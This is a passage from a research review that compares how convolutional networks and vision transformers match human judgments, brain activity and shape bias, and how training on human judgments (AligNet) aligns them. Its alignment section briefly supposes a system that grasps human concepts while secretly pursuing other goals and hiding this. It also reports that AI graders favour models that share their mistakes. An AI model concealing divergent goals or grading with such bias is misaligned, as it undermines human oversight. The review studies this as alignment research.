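Here μ is the average over all the networks, α_a and β_t are what the architecture and the training add on average, and ε is the variation between repeated runs. The interaction, γ_at, is what a particular combination of architecture and training adds beyond those averages. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) estimates what share of the variation in scores comes from each part.

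Published models rarely cover every combination of architecture and training. In the invented example below, a network's similarity to people depends only on its training dataset. Networks trained on a small dataset all score 40, and those trained on a large one all score 60.

| Design | Small dataset | Large dataset | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 8 models, each scoring 40 | 2 models, each scoring 60 | 44 |
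| ViT | 2 models, each scoring 40 | 8 models, each scoring 60 | 56 |

The ViTs average 12 points more than the CNNs, but within each column the two designs score the same. Comparing only the averages would attribute an effect of the data to architecture, and adding more models with the same imbalance would make that error look more certain. Comparing within columns avoids the error here. If all the CNNs had been trained on the small dataset and all the ViTs on the large one, no calculation could separate the effects of architecture and data.

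Matching training recipes is also difficult, because a recipe tuned for CNNs may train a ViT badly, and the comparison would then partly measure poor training. Giving each architecture the recipe that suits it best avoids this, but then the recipes could cause some of the difference in results.

### CNNs and transformers under similar training

The best-known comparisons of CNNs and transformers under matched training measured robustness, not similarity to people. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (Bai et al., 2021) found that CNNs resisted adversarial attacks about as well as transformers when trained with the transformers' recipe. Transformers still did better on images unlike the training set, which Bai and colleagues attributed largely to self-attention. *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* (Pinto et al., 2022) included newer CNNs, particularly ConvNeXt,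 and found no clear winner. Some of the transformers' advantage in the earlier study may therefore have come from comparing them with an older CNN.

Shape bias allows a similar comparison on a human yardstick. Four of Vishniakov and colleagues' scores form a two-by-two grid.

| Model | Shape bias after training on labels (%) | Shape bias after training on captions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 33.3 | 45.9 |
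| ViT-Base | 39.8 | 46.4 |

Averaged over the grid, training on captions instead of labels adds 9.6 points and using a ViT adds 3.5. The two factors interact, as the ViT leads by 6.5 points after training on labels but by only 0.5 after training on captions. Training accounts for 81% of the variation among the four scores, architecture for 11% and the interaction for 8%.

These percentages apply only to the designs in this grid. Architecture would look far more important if BagNet-33 replaced ConvNeXt. The caption-trained networks had different training images as well as a different objective, so "training" covers several changes at once. Each cell has only one network, so the interaction can't be separated from ordinary variation between runs.

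### Choosing the odd one out

Muttenthaler and colleagues gave networks an odd-one-out test based on 1.46 million answers from an earlier online study. In that study, 5,301 participants saw three objects at a time, drawn from 1,854 kinds, and picked the odd one out.

A network never sees the question. It processes the three images separately, and the researchers compare the resulting lists of numbers, x, by the angle between them:

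similarity(i, j) = x_iᵀx_j / (‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖)

The two most similar images form a pair, and the third counts as the network's choice of odd one out. Guessing would match a person's answer a third of the time. The candelabra is the obvious answer when the other images are a cat and a dog, but people disagree on many triplets, such as a knife, a table and a candelabra. This disagreement limits the best possible match with human answers to about 67%.

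ImageNet accuracy hardly predicted how often a network agreed with people (r = 0.099). Muttenthaler and colleagues then compared networks that differed in only one respect. Agreement varied substantially among ResNet-50s trained with different objectives. It was about the same among networks with different architectures and the same objective, even though their ImageNet accuracies varied widely. Network size made no visible difference either.

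This is good evidence that many differences in design don't matter for these judgments, but it is weaker evidence about the difference between convolution and attention. The matched architectures came from a 2019 study, a year before the ViT appeared, so that subset can't be used to compare the two. The wider collection includes ViTs, but its models also differ in training.

Two contrastive methods, SimCLR and MoCo-v2, matched human judgments more closely than three self-supervised methods that only pull together the representations of copies of the same photograph, even though those three had higher ImageNet accuracy. The effect of the objective therefore didn't just reflect how well the networks were trained. Pushing the representations of different photographs apart apparently helps a network organise objects as people do, even when it doesn't help the network classify them.

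Muttenthaler and colleagues then asked whether the networks lacked the information that people use or merely gave it the wrong weight. They learned a matrix W that transforms each network's features, so that the similarity between images i and j becomes:

S_ij = (W x_i)ᵀ(W x_j)

For a triplet i, j and k, the predicted probability that people find i and j most alike is:

p = exp(S_ij) / [exp(S_ij) + exp(S_ik) + exp(S_jk)]

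Training sets W to make people's answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large values in W. W can stretch, shrink and mix the features, but it can't add information that the network discarded.

The transformation substantially improved agreement on objects not used to fit it, and it also improved agreement on two other datasets, for which people had arranged pictures on a screen by similarity. So the networks contained much relevant information that their original similarities didn't reflect. After the transformation, networks trained with different objectives also differed less from one another, which suggests that objectives partly change how strongly a network represents a feature rather than whether it represents it. Better-performing architectures and larger networks still had no advantage.

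Training data made a limited difference. After the transformation, models trained on captions and a very large ViT trained on private labelled images matched people better than models trained on ImageNet. But they all scored between 60% and 61.5%, even though the caption datasets ranged from 400 million to 6.6 billion images. A model fitted directly to the human judgments reached about 64%, so there was room to improve, but Muttenthaler and colleagues doubt that more data alone would be enough.

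Training on more natural categories didn't improve agreement with people either. Networks trained on ecoset, a dataset of everyday categories intended to produce more human-like vision, agreed with people less than networks trained on ImageNet did.

### Predicting brain activity

Comparisons with the brain usually rely on regression. People look at a set of photographs while a scanner records activity in thousands of small blocks of the brain, called voxels. The same photographs go through a network, and the regression finds the weights W that best predict the recordings Y from the network's features X:

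minimise ‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

The second term discourages large weights. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity for photographs left out of the fit.

Convolution seems to matter little on this measure once a network is trained. In *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models*, Conwell et al. (2021) reported that lacking convolution had very little effect on how well transformers and MLP-Mixers predicted brain data. The training task had a clear effect, and models trained on categorisation or with self-supervision predicted the data relatively well.

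*A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2024), a larger study by some of the same researchers, used controlled comparisons. It found that CNNs and transformers predicted human visual cortex activity almost equally well when other factors were the same. Training images had the largest and most consistent effect. Purely visual contrastive training and training with captions also gave nearly equal results. This need not conflict with the earlier finding about tasks, because these two objectives are more alike than the wide range of tasks in the 2021 study.

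Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, went further by training their own networks. They used DINOv3, a self-supervised ViT that succeeded DINOv2, and varied its size, training length and the kind of image it learned from. They then compared it with brain scans of eight people and with magnetic recordings, which track brain activity over time, from four others.

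Size had a small but consistent effect. The average score rose from 0.096 for a network with 21 million weights to 0.107 for one with 1.1 billion. Training had a larger effect, raising the score of the 7-billion-weight version from 0.03 to 0.09. These figures are low because they average over many voxels; the best voxel reached 0.45. The score got halfway to its final value after about 2% of the training, or some 800 million images. Matches with the prefrontal cortex took much longer to develop than those with early visual areas.

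To test the effect of image type, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a 300-million-weight network on 10 million images each. One learned from everyday photographs, another from satellite images and a third from microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like with training, but the network trained on photographs scored highest, even in V1. Raugel and colleagues can't tell whether the difference comes from the photographs' content or from simpler properties such as their colours and textures.

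All of these networks are ViTs that differ architecturally only in size. The experiment separates the effects of size, training length and image type better than a collection of published models could, but it can't show what would have happened with convolutions. As a check, Raugel and colleagues tested seven other networks, including ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, two other ViTs and CLIP. Their scores were similar after training but varied much more with random weights, probably because of the networks' different inductive biases.

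### Networks with random weights

That last result suggests looking for architecture's effect in untrained networks. Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) did so in *Convolutional architectures are cortex-aligned de novo*. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, they compared dozens of wide networks with random weights with brain recordings from monkeys and people. Some of the CNNs matched the recordings almost as well as classic pretrained models did. These CNNs shrank their feature maps from layer to layer while adding many more filters. Similar changes helped other architectures much less.

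A CNN with random weights has arbitrary filters, but because of convolution and pooling, its output still changes little when an object moves slightly. With enough filters, some will happen to respond to patterns that the visual cortex also responds to, and the regression can give those filters more weight. The regression learns from brain data, so the match does depend on some learning. But the other architectures also used a regression and gained less from being wide, which makes this some of the best evidence that convolution itself contributes something brain-like.

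Kuhn et al. (2025), in *Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment*, used an automated search to find architectures that match brain data. The resulting networks had random weights but matched brain data better than pretrained classifiers did. This is weaker evidence for architecture because the search used brain data to shape the architecture instead of the weights. Still, designs chosen to match later visual areas became competitive classifiers when Kuhn et al. trained them on labels, so the search evidently found something more general than a way to raise the brain-match score.

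*Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment* (Wang and Ponce, 2025), a commentary on the work by Kazemian and colleagues, says that structure alone can *help* to explain the match between brains and models. That is safer than concluding that training is unnecessary, since the comparison was with classic pretrained networks, not the best ones available.

### From random weights to full training

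A match before training might persist, or training might make it irrelevant. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) tracked more than 600 networks throughout training. They trained ResNets, EfficientNets, ConvNeXts, ViTs, AlexNet and the recurrent CORnet-S on ImageNet and ecoset, using subsets from one image per class up to the full datasets.

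Their neural score measures how well a network's features predict recordings from four visual areas in monkeys, from V1 to the inferotemporal cortex (IT), which is important for recognising objects. For their behavioural score, they train a simple classifier to name objects from the network's features for 2,160 images, then compare which objects it confuses in another 240 images with the confusions primates make.

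ResNets and EfficientNets (both CNNs) had fairly high neural scores before any training, and CORnet-S scored well with little data. ViTs started lower and needed more data before their scores began to rise. With the full datasets, the architectures ended up with similar scores.

Before training, every network's behavioural score was close to zero. A regression could evidently use a random CNN's features to predict neural responses, but a classifier using the same kind of features couldn't reproduce primates' confusions between objects. The three yardsticks of human-likeness all depend on what people do or which evidence they use, so a design that resembles the cortex before training may have no advantage on any of them.

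Not all convolutional networks get the head start, either. ConvNeXt is a CNN, but its score started low and improved slowly, much like those of the ViTs. Gokce and Schrimpf group it with designs that have a weak inductive bias. It shares some features with ViTs, such as first cutting the image into small patches that don't overlap. The experiment doesn't show which of its features lowers the initial score.

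Gokce and Schrimpf trained ConvNeXts and ViTs with the recipes their designers had developed, and the other networks with a simpler recipe with random crops and flips. The recipes could have affected how quickly each design improved, which could explain some of the later differences. They can't explain differences between untrained networks, except through how they set the starting weights. Gokce and Schrimpf also used fully trained networks to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, which might disadvantage an untrained network whose best layer was elsewhere.

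The effect of the training objective depended on the architecture. ResNet-50 developed in much the same way whether it was trained with labels, SimCLR or DINO. A small ViT needed many more training steps to reach a given level of similarity to the brain with labels than with either self-supervised method. Researchers who compared the two designs early in training on labels would conclude that the CNN was clearly more brain-like, but they would find little difference after longer training or with a different objective.

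Gokce and Schrimpf also fitted curves that predict the scores from C, the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10¹³ operations:

behavioural score = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

neural score = 0.48 − 0.55 C^(−0.16)

The neural score levels off at 0.48. The behavioural score has no such limit, but its exponent is so small that halving the remaining distance to 1 would take roughly 100,000 times as much computation. According to the fitted formula, the best overall score with ten times as much computation comes from using about five times as much data and a network twice as large.

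Muttenthaler and colleagues found no benefit from larger networks, but they measured a different kind of behaviour from Gokce and Schrimpf. Confusions between objects depend on how well a network recognises them, and in Gokce and Schrimpf's data the behavioural score closely tracked accuracy. Choosing the odd one out doesn't require naming anything, and accuracy barely predicted how human-like those choices were. Larger networks can therefore behave more like humans on one test and not on another.

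### When accurate networks stop resembling the cortex

Linsley and colleagues report that, on the Brain-Score benchmark, networks predicted neural responses in inferior temporal (IT) cortex better as their ImageNet accuracy rose to about 70%. The best networks at that accuracy explained about half of the variation in the responses. Above it, more accurate networks made worse predictions. They found a similar reversal in recordings from monkeys that looked at different parts of natural images. EVA-02, a 2023 model that was more accurate than people on a relabelled ImageNet, matched IT no better than MobileNetV3, a compact network from 2019.

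Gokce and Schrimpf may find a plateau where Linsley and colleagues find a decline partly because the two groups summarise their data differently. Gokce and Schrimpf average over four visual areas and fit a curve that can only level off. Linsley and colleagues look at IT alone and trace the best networks at each level of accuracy. Both groups agree that making current networks larger and more accurate isn't making them better models of the visual cortex.

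To find out which design choices mattered for the match to IT, Linsley and colleagues divided their networks into less accurate and more accurate groups and ran an ANOVA on each. Among the less accurate networks, the match was related to ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data. Among the more accurate ones, no factor they tested explained the differences in the match. These factors included architecture type, the number of layers and weights, and the use of web-scale data.

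This counts against architecture and training equally, at least as they vary among current models. Engineers built nearly all of these networks to do well on the same benchmarks, and an ANOVA can't detect the effect of something that hardly varies. The networks were also published models, not a set built to pair every architecture with every training method, so newer architectures may often have come with more data and newer training recipes, as in the invented example.

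Training with the neural harmonizer, which uses the ClickMe maps and was missing from the collection, did make networks significantly better at predicting IT. Linsley and colleagues therefore expect better models of biological vision to come from more natural images, training routines and objectives. They think hand-built biological features such as recurrence may be unnecessary, partly because they are hard to scale up. The experiment supports their view of training more than their view of architecture, since it shows that one kind of training helps but doesn't test whether a different architecture would help as well.

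### What a brain score can miss

If two architectures predict brain data equally well, they may have learned similar features, or the score may not reflect the differences between their features. The second possibility is quite likely when the score is based on regression.

Two networks could each have one feature for an object's outline and another for its surface. The outline feature might vary ten times as much as the surface feature in the first network, but only a tenth as much in the second. The networks might then classify the same cue-conflict image differently. But a regression can multiply each feature by whatever weight best fits the brain recordings, so both networks could predict the recordings about equally well. The penalty on large weights reduces this flexibility but doesn't remove it.

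Storrs and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, found that considerably different architectures predicted data from this brain region about equally well once they were trained and fitted to brain data. Conwell, Prince and colleagues suspect that the usual methods of linking models to brains are too flexible, because their networks predicted brain data similarly well despite having clearly different representations.

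However, flexible fitting can't explain everything. The matched architectures already scored about the same when Muttenthaler and colleagues compared the networks' similarities with people's judgments before any fitting.

Another reason for similar scores is that trained networks have a lot in common. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, analysed hundreds of thousands of dimensions, or patterns of variation, in the features of networks with different architectures, tasks and training data. The dimensions that best matched the human brain were those that many networks had learned. Reducing a network to fewer than ten of its most widely shared dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

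This can be read as evidence that architecture is unimportant, since very different designs learn the same brain-like features. It also means that the similarity score largely reflects what the networks share and barely reflects what is specific to a CNN or a ViT. A difference in how the two use the arrangement of an object's parts could easily go unnoticed.

The visual cortex may not be a good reference for that ability. *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (Jagadeesh and Gardner, 2022) combined an odd-one-out task with brain scans and comparisons with neural networks. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, both brain activity and the networks distinguished the odd image when it showed a different category, but not when the task was to tell a natural image from synthetic ones with scrambled features. People can readily see that a picture is scrambled, so a network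 that ignores the arrangement of parts could match these cortical responses well and still process objects quite differently from a person. People presumably detect the scrambling through other parts of the brain or further processing of the same signals.

Comparisons between architectures also depend on the test images, because two networks can predict brain responses about equally well on ordinary photographs but differ much more on other images. *A 7T fMRI dataset of synthetic images for out-of-distribution modeling of vision* compared AlexNet with a ViT trained to classify images. On images like those used to fit the regression, AlexNet predicted the early visual areas better and the ViT predicted the later ones better, with differences of at most 10% of the explainable variance. On unfamiliar synthetic images, the ViT was better in both early and later areas, by as much as 25%. The comparison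 doesn't isolate the effect of attention, because AlexNet is a much older network that differs from the ViT in other ways too.

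## What human-like features would contribute to AI alignment

Human-like features could contribute to AI alignment by helping a system generalize from instructions as people intend. Nobody can describe every situation in advance, so a system always has to extend an instruction, or a set of examples, to cases its author never mentioned. Suppose someone labels a photograph of a lizard "animal" and expects a network to find other animals. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff et al., 2024) reports that an ordinary label-trained ViT represents lizards much like some plants and fruits, because the photographs share textures, colours or backgrounds. It might therefore extend the label to a leaf, whereas a network that groups things as people do is more likely to extend it to a dog.

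A network with human-like features should also fail more predictably. If it has trouble with the images that people find hard, a supervisor knows which answers to check. If its features correspond to human concepts, an engineer inspecting the network can name what it is tracking and notice when a decision depends on something irrelevant.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, regard shared representations as a precursor to expressing common values, and representational alignment as a tangible way to make progress on AI alignment. They illustrate this with a 16th-century alchemist and a modern chemist who watch the same experiment. Both know the materials well, but they would struggle to explain their values to each other or to draw the same lesson from the result.

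A system with human-like concepts could understand an instruction exactly as its author did and still pursue something else, and its grasp of those concepts might even help it hide this. Someone who thinks the main danger comes from systems with the wrong goals can therefore accept every result about shape bias and error consistency and still consider them marginal to safety. The argument for human-like features is stronger when the concern is accidents in which a system tries to do what people asked but gets the concept wrong. Experiments with image classifiers can only test this kind of failure, because a classifier just assigns labels.

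### Learning from a few examples

Sucholutsky and Griffiths worked out how similar representations should affect learning. In their model, a teacher describes a new object to a student by answering questions such as "is it closer to the cat than to the car?" Each answer carries one bit. If the two represent objects differently, the student will misinterpret some of the answers. Let ε be the probability that any given answer would be reversed in the student's own representation. The information that gets through per answer is then:

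C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

The minimum number of answers the student needs is proportional to 1/C. Compared with perfect agreement, the student needs about 1.9 times as many answers when ε is 0.1 and about 8.4 times as many when ε is 0.3. At 0.5, the answers carry no information. Above 0.5, they become useful again because a student who knows that most answers are reversed can flip them. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship between similarity and learning speed, with the slowest learning at intermediate similarity.

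Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 vision networks with 425,000 similarity judgments from about 1,200 people. They then gave the networks between one and 80 labelled examples of each class in CIFAR-100. The networks most similar to people learned best, though across all the networks the relationship between similarity to people and learning was roughly U-shaped. Accuracy on unfamiliar images, shown in the table as percentages, followed the same pattern.

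| Test images | Five networks most like people | Five closest to the average | Five least like people |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A (photographs that networks tend to misclassify) | 59.9 | 10.3 | 30.9 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 61.6 | 39.2 | 51.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch (black-and-white sketches) | 48.1 | 26.9 | 38.1 |

These are raw averages, so part of the gap may exist because some networks are better classifiers in general. After adjusting for ImageNet accuracy, Sucholutsky and Griffiths found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.24 between a network's accuracy on these images and how far the network's similarity was from average, in either direction.

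If intermediate similarity really is worse than low similarity, making a network slightly more human-like could do harm. The experiment doesn't show this directly, because it only compares existing networks. The theory also probably doesn't explain the left side of the U. It would require the least human-like networks to disagree with people on more than half of the comparisons, which seems unlikely for good classifiers, and the "average" networks are only average for this collection. The left side may instead reflect differences between families of networks. All the BEiT models, which are ViTs, had very low similarity to people and learned well from few examples, possibly for reasons unrelated to the theory.

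On the right side of the U, models with more human-like features tend to perform better. The relationship was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look very different from the objects in the similarity judgments. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also point out that human representations may be of little use in fields such as protein folding, where a model should match the physical laws instead.

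### Does shape bias itself make networks robust?

Training on stylised images can raise both shape bias and robustness. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) tested whether the shape bias causes the robustness by training a ResNet-18 on edge maps, which keep an object's outlines and remove its surfaces. They used 20 ImageNet classes and also trained networks on several mixtures of edges, styles and photographs. Every network had some training on ordinary photographs and reached about 87% accuracy on them. The table gives each network's answers to 100 cue-conflict images and its average accuracy on photographs with noise, blur and other damage.

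| Additional training images | Shape answers | Texture answers | Accuracy on damaged photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 64.7 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 77.6 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 62.0 |
| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 71.8 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 79.0 |

Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers but slightly lowered accuracy on damaged photographs. Of the networks with additional training, the most robust gave the fewest shape answers. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the varied styles improve robustness and that shape bias is mostly a by-product.

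They also found that an ordinary network already contains robust features but gives them little weight. Adjusting only the settings that rescale features in the normalisation layers raised accuracy on blurred photographs from 43% to 77%. This is not a practical defence, because the adjustment used the same kind of blur as the test. But much of the improvement came from reweighting existing features, as it did with the linear transformation that brought networks' similarity judgments closer to people's. Such reweighting doesn't require a new architecture.

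Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in their training. Networks with more shape bias, a human-like trait, were less accurate on ordinary ImageNet photographs. When adversarially trained networks were excluded, shape bias correlated with better accuracy only on sketches, cartoons and similar renditions, and only moderately. Networks that could recognise some images from their high frequencies alone, which people can hardly do, tended to generalise better, except against adversarial attacks. Gavrikov and Keuper suspect that shortcuts in the datasets may be partly responsible. They also note that interpretability or alignment could still be a reason to change such biases.

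Both studies measured shape bias on cue-conflict images, so they show only that a higher score on that test is not enough for robustness. A network that used the arrangement of an object's parts might still be more robust, as the Configural Shape Score results suggest.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested shape bias with an attack that alters an image drastically while keeping the network's answer correct, whereas most adversarial attacks alter an image slightly to change the answer. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 remained 100% accurate and almost fully confident on heavily altered images. Five people in a small pilot recognised only 8% of these images. A supervisor relying on the network's confidence would have had no warning that anything was wrong.

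The attack destroyed texture sooner than edges. Borji assumed that ViTs rely more on shape than CNNs do, and so predicted that a ViT would recognise the altered images better than a second CNN. The ViT did worse. At all but the mildest alterations, it kept a smaller share of its accuracy on unaltered images than the CNN did, by 8 to 11 percentage points.

This counts against the idea that choosing a ViT makes a system safer, but it is weak evidence against shape bias. The ViT was very small, trained from scratch and less accurate than the CNN to begin with. The altered images were also made to preserve the features one CNN relied on, and a second CNN probably shares more of those features than a ViT does. Since people couldn't recognise the most heavily altered images either, a network that fails on them is arguably more human-like.

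### Looking inside, and checking answers

*Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence on whether human-like features are easier to inspect. It identifies the properties of objects, or dimensions, that best predicted 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by people and 20 million by the network VGG-16. There were 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters found that most of the human dimensions concerned meaning, such as whether something is food. The network's dimensions more often concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or mixed appearance with meaning. Four other networks showed the same tendency.

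The raters also found the network's dimensions harder to interpret overall, which supports the inspection argument. Many individual dimensions looked clear, and heatmaps and generated images seemed to confirm their labels, but a direct comparison showed that these dimensions only approximated the human ones. An engineer could easily label one of them "animals" and miss the images where it tracks something else. Inspectors might therefore be too confident that they understand a partly human-like network.

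AI systems may do much of the checking of other AI systems. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) studied this in language models, extending error consistency (κ) to account for which wrong answer a model gives and the probability it assigns to each option. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Nine models graded other models' answers without seeing the correct ones. They gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjustment for accuracy, so a model is a poor choice to check another that makes similar mistakes.

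When a network fails on the same images as people, a human supervisor can anticipate its errors more easily, but the network is less likely to catch the supervisor's own errors. High error consistency (κ) with people is therefore desirable in a system that people oversee, but much less so in one meant to check their work.

Varying the architecture may not make models' errors independent enough. In Geirhos and colleagues' experiments, CNNs with quite different designs failed on much the same images. In a preliminary analysis of language models, Goel and colleagues found that alternatives to the transformer, such as the state-space model Mamba, may not add enough diversity. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, compared 78 vision models with various architectures, objectives and datasets, and found that the more tasks models could solve, the more alike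 their representations were. They argue that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. If that continues, developers will find it harder to get independent checkers just by choosing a different architecture.

### Training on human judgments

Developers can also make a network more human-like by training it on people's judgments. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) gives the example of a fox, a cat and a starfish. Most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most vision models pick the cat because they depend more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Lampinen and Greff's team developed AligNet, a method for correcting such differences, and published it in *Nature* in November 2025.

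Researchers had already collected millions of human odd-one-out choices, but these covered too few images. A large network trained directly on them would memorise the images and lose many of its earlier skills. AligNet avoids this by first building a teacher. Muttenthaler and colleagues kept a large SigLIP model fixed and used the human choices to train only a linear transformation of its output. This raised the teacher's agreement with people from 44.2% to 61.7%, close to the limit of about 67%. They fitted the transformation to estimated probabilities, not just single choices, so the teacher also learned which triplets people find ambiguous.

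The teacher then sorted the ImageNet photographs into clusters and answered 10 million new triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another. Finally, the team trained other networks, the students, to reproduce the teacher's answers. For each triplet, let p be the teacher's probabilities that each of the three possible pairs is the most similar, and q the student's. The training objective is:

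L = average of Σ p log(p/q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

The first term shrinks as the student's probabilities approach the teacher's. The second keeps the student's weights θ near their starting values θ₀, so that it doesn't lose what it has already learned.

The students were all ViTs, but some had earlier learned from labels, others through self-supervision (DINO and DINOv2) or from captions (SigLIP and CapPa). To test them, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out choices from 473 people. The table shows the percentage of the time that the models and individual people matched the majority answer.

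| Triplet | One person | Models before AligNet | Models after AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects from broadly different categories | 61.9 | 36.1–57.4 | 65.7–68.6 |
| Objects from the same category | 65.9 | 46.0–62.9 | 58.9–62.9 |

The gain was largest for broad categories, where a label-trained ViT-B had done little better than guessing (33%). The models could score above the human score because they learned from many people's choices, and the average of those choices is closer to the majority answer than one person's choice is. On a third kind of triplet, with two objects from one class and one from another, several models had already done about as well as people.

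AligNet also changed which cases the models were uncertain about. For broad categories, the correlation between a model's uncertainty and the time people took to answer rose from at most 0.18 before AligNet training to between 0.48 and 0.51 after it. This is probably the result most relevant to supervision, because a person can better anticipate which cases will be difficult for the model.

Generalisation improved too. The models did better in 32 of 40 comparisons across ten datasets when given one labelled image per class. They became more accurate on every test in which the training and test images showed different subtypes of a class, and their accuracy on ImageNet-A rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Human judgments may not have produced all of these gains, because the models also learned from a strong SigLIP teacher, and copying a better model can improve accuracy whether or not that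 model is human-like.

Muttenthaler and colleagues mention limits of their work. The judgments leave out context, individuals and cultures differ, and human judgment has flaws that a technical system shouldn't necessarily copy. Their main experiments also don't test whether the retrained models are easier for people to inspect.

### Architecture or judgments?

Training with AligNet clearly does more to make similarity judgments human-like than any known choice of architecture. It raised a ViT-B's agreement with people on broad categories from 36.1% to at least 65.7% without changing the network's design. In the earlier odd-one-out study, networks with different architectures and the same objective agreed with people about equally well. The AligNet paper cites that finding as a reason for using only ViTs, so its experiments can't show whether a CNN would gain as much. The neural harmonizer,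 which trains networks on human importance maps, worked on both CNNs and a ViT, so training on human judgments would probably work on both too.

AligNet is also easier to adopt than a more human-like architecture, because it can start from a finished model and existing human judgments. A new architecture would have to be trained from scratch. Developers choose architectures mainly for how well they scale and how efficiently they run on available hardware, so a new one would have to compete on both. Muttenthaler and colleagues observe that every large vision model in practical use is based on the ViT. The new architecture's advantage would also have to persist through large-scale training, and the architectures in Gokce and Schrimpf's study became more alike as they trained.

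Architecture still matters when it prevents a network from using the right evidence. A BagNet, for example, could not compare distant parts of an object however much it was trained on human judgments. Among mainstream designs that can make such comparisons, choosing the right training seems more worthwhile than changing the architecture.

### From vision to language models

The evidence about convolution and attention hardly carries over to language models, because most of them are transformers and text has no textures or outlines. Training on human judgments could carry over more easily. Muttenthaler and colleagues expect language models to have a similar weakness, because predicting words mostly teaches a model to distinguish between likely candidates rather than to learn how more distant concepts relate. They suggest that a method like AligNet could help, but they tested AligNet only on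 vision models.

Learning from language doesn't seem to solve the problem by itself. On Levels, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which process both text and images, did about as well as the better vision models before AligNet, or slightly better, but substantially worse than the models after it. Still, language and vision models may have enough in common for some lessons to transfer. Huh and colleagues found that the better a language model predicts text, the more its representations of captions resemble a vision model's representations of the matching images. However, both kinds of model could still differ from people in the same way.

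The difference between sharing people's concepts and sharing their goals matters more for language models than for image classifiers, because language models also carry out tasks for people. An odd-one-out test could show whether a model represents a bribe as more similar to a gift or to a theft, but researchers have to test the model's behavior to find out whether it would offer a bribe.
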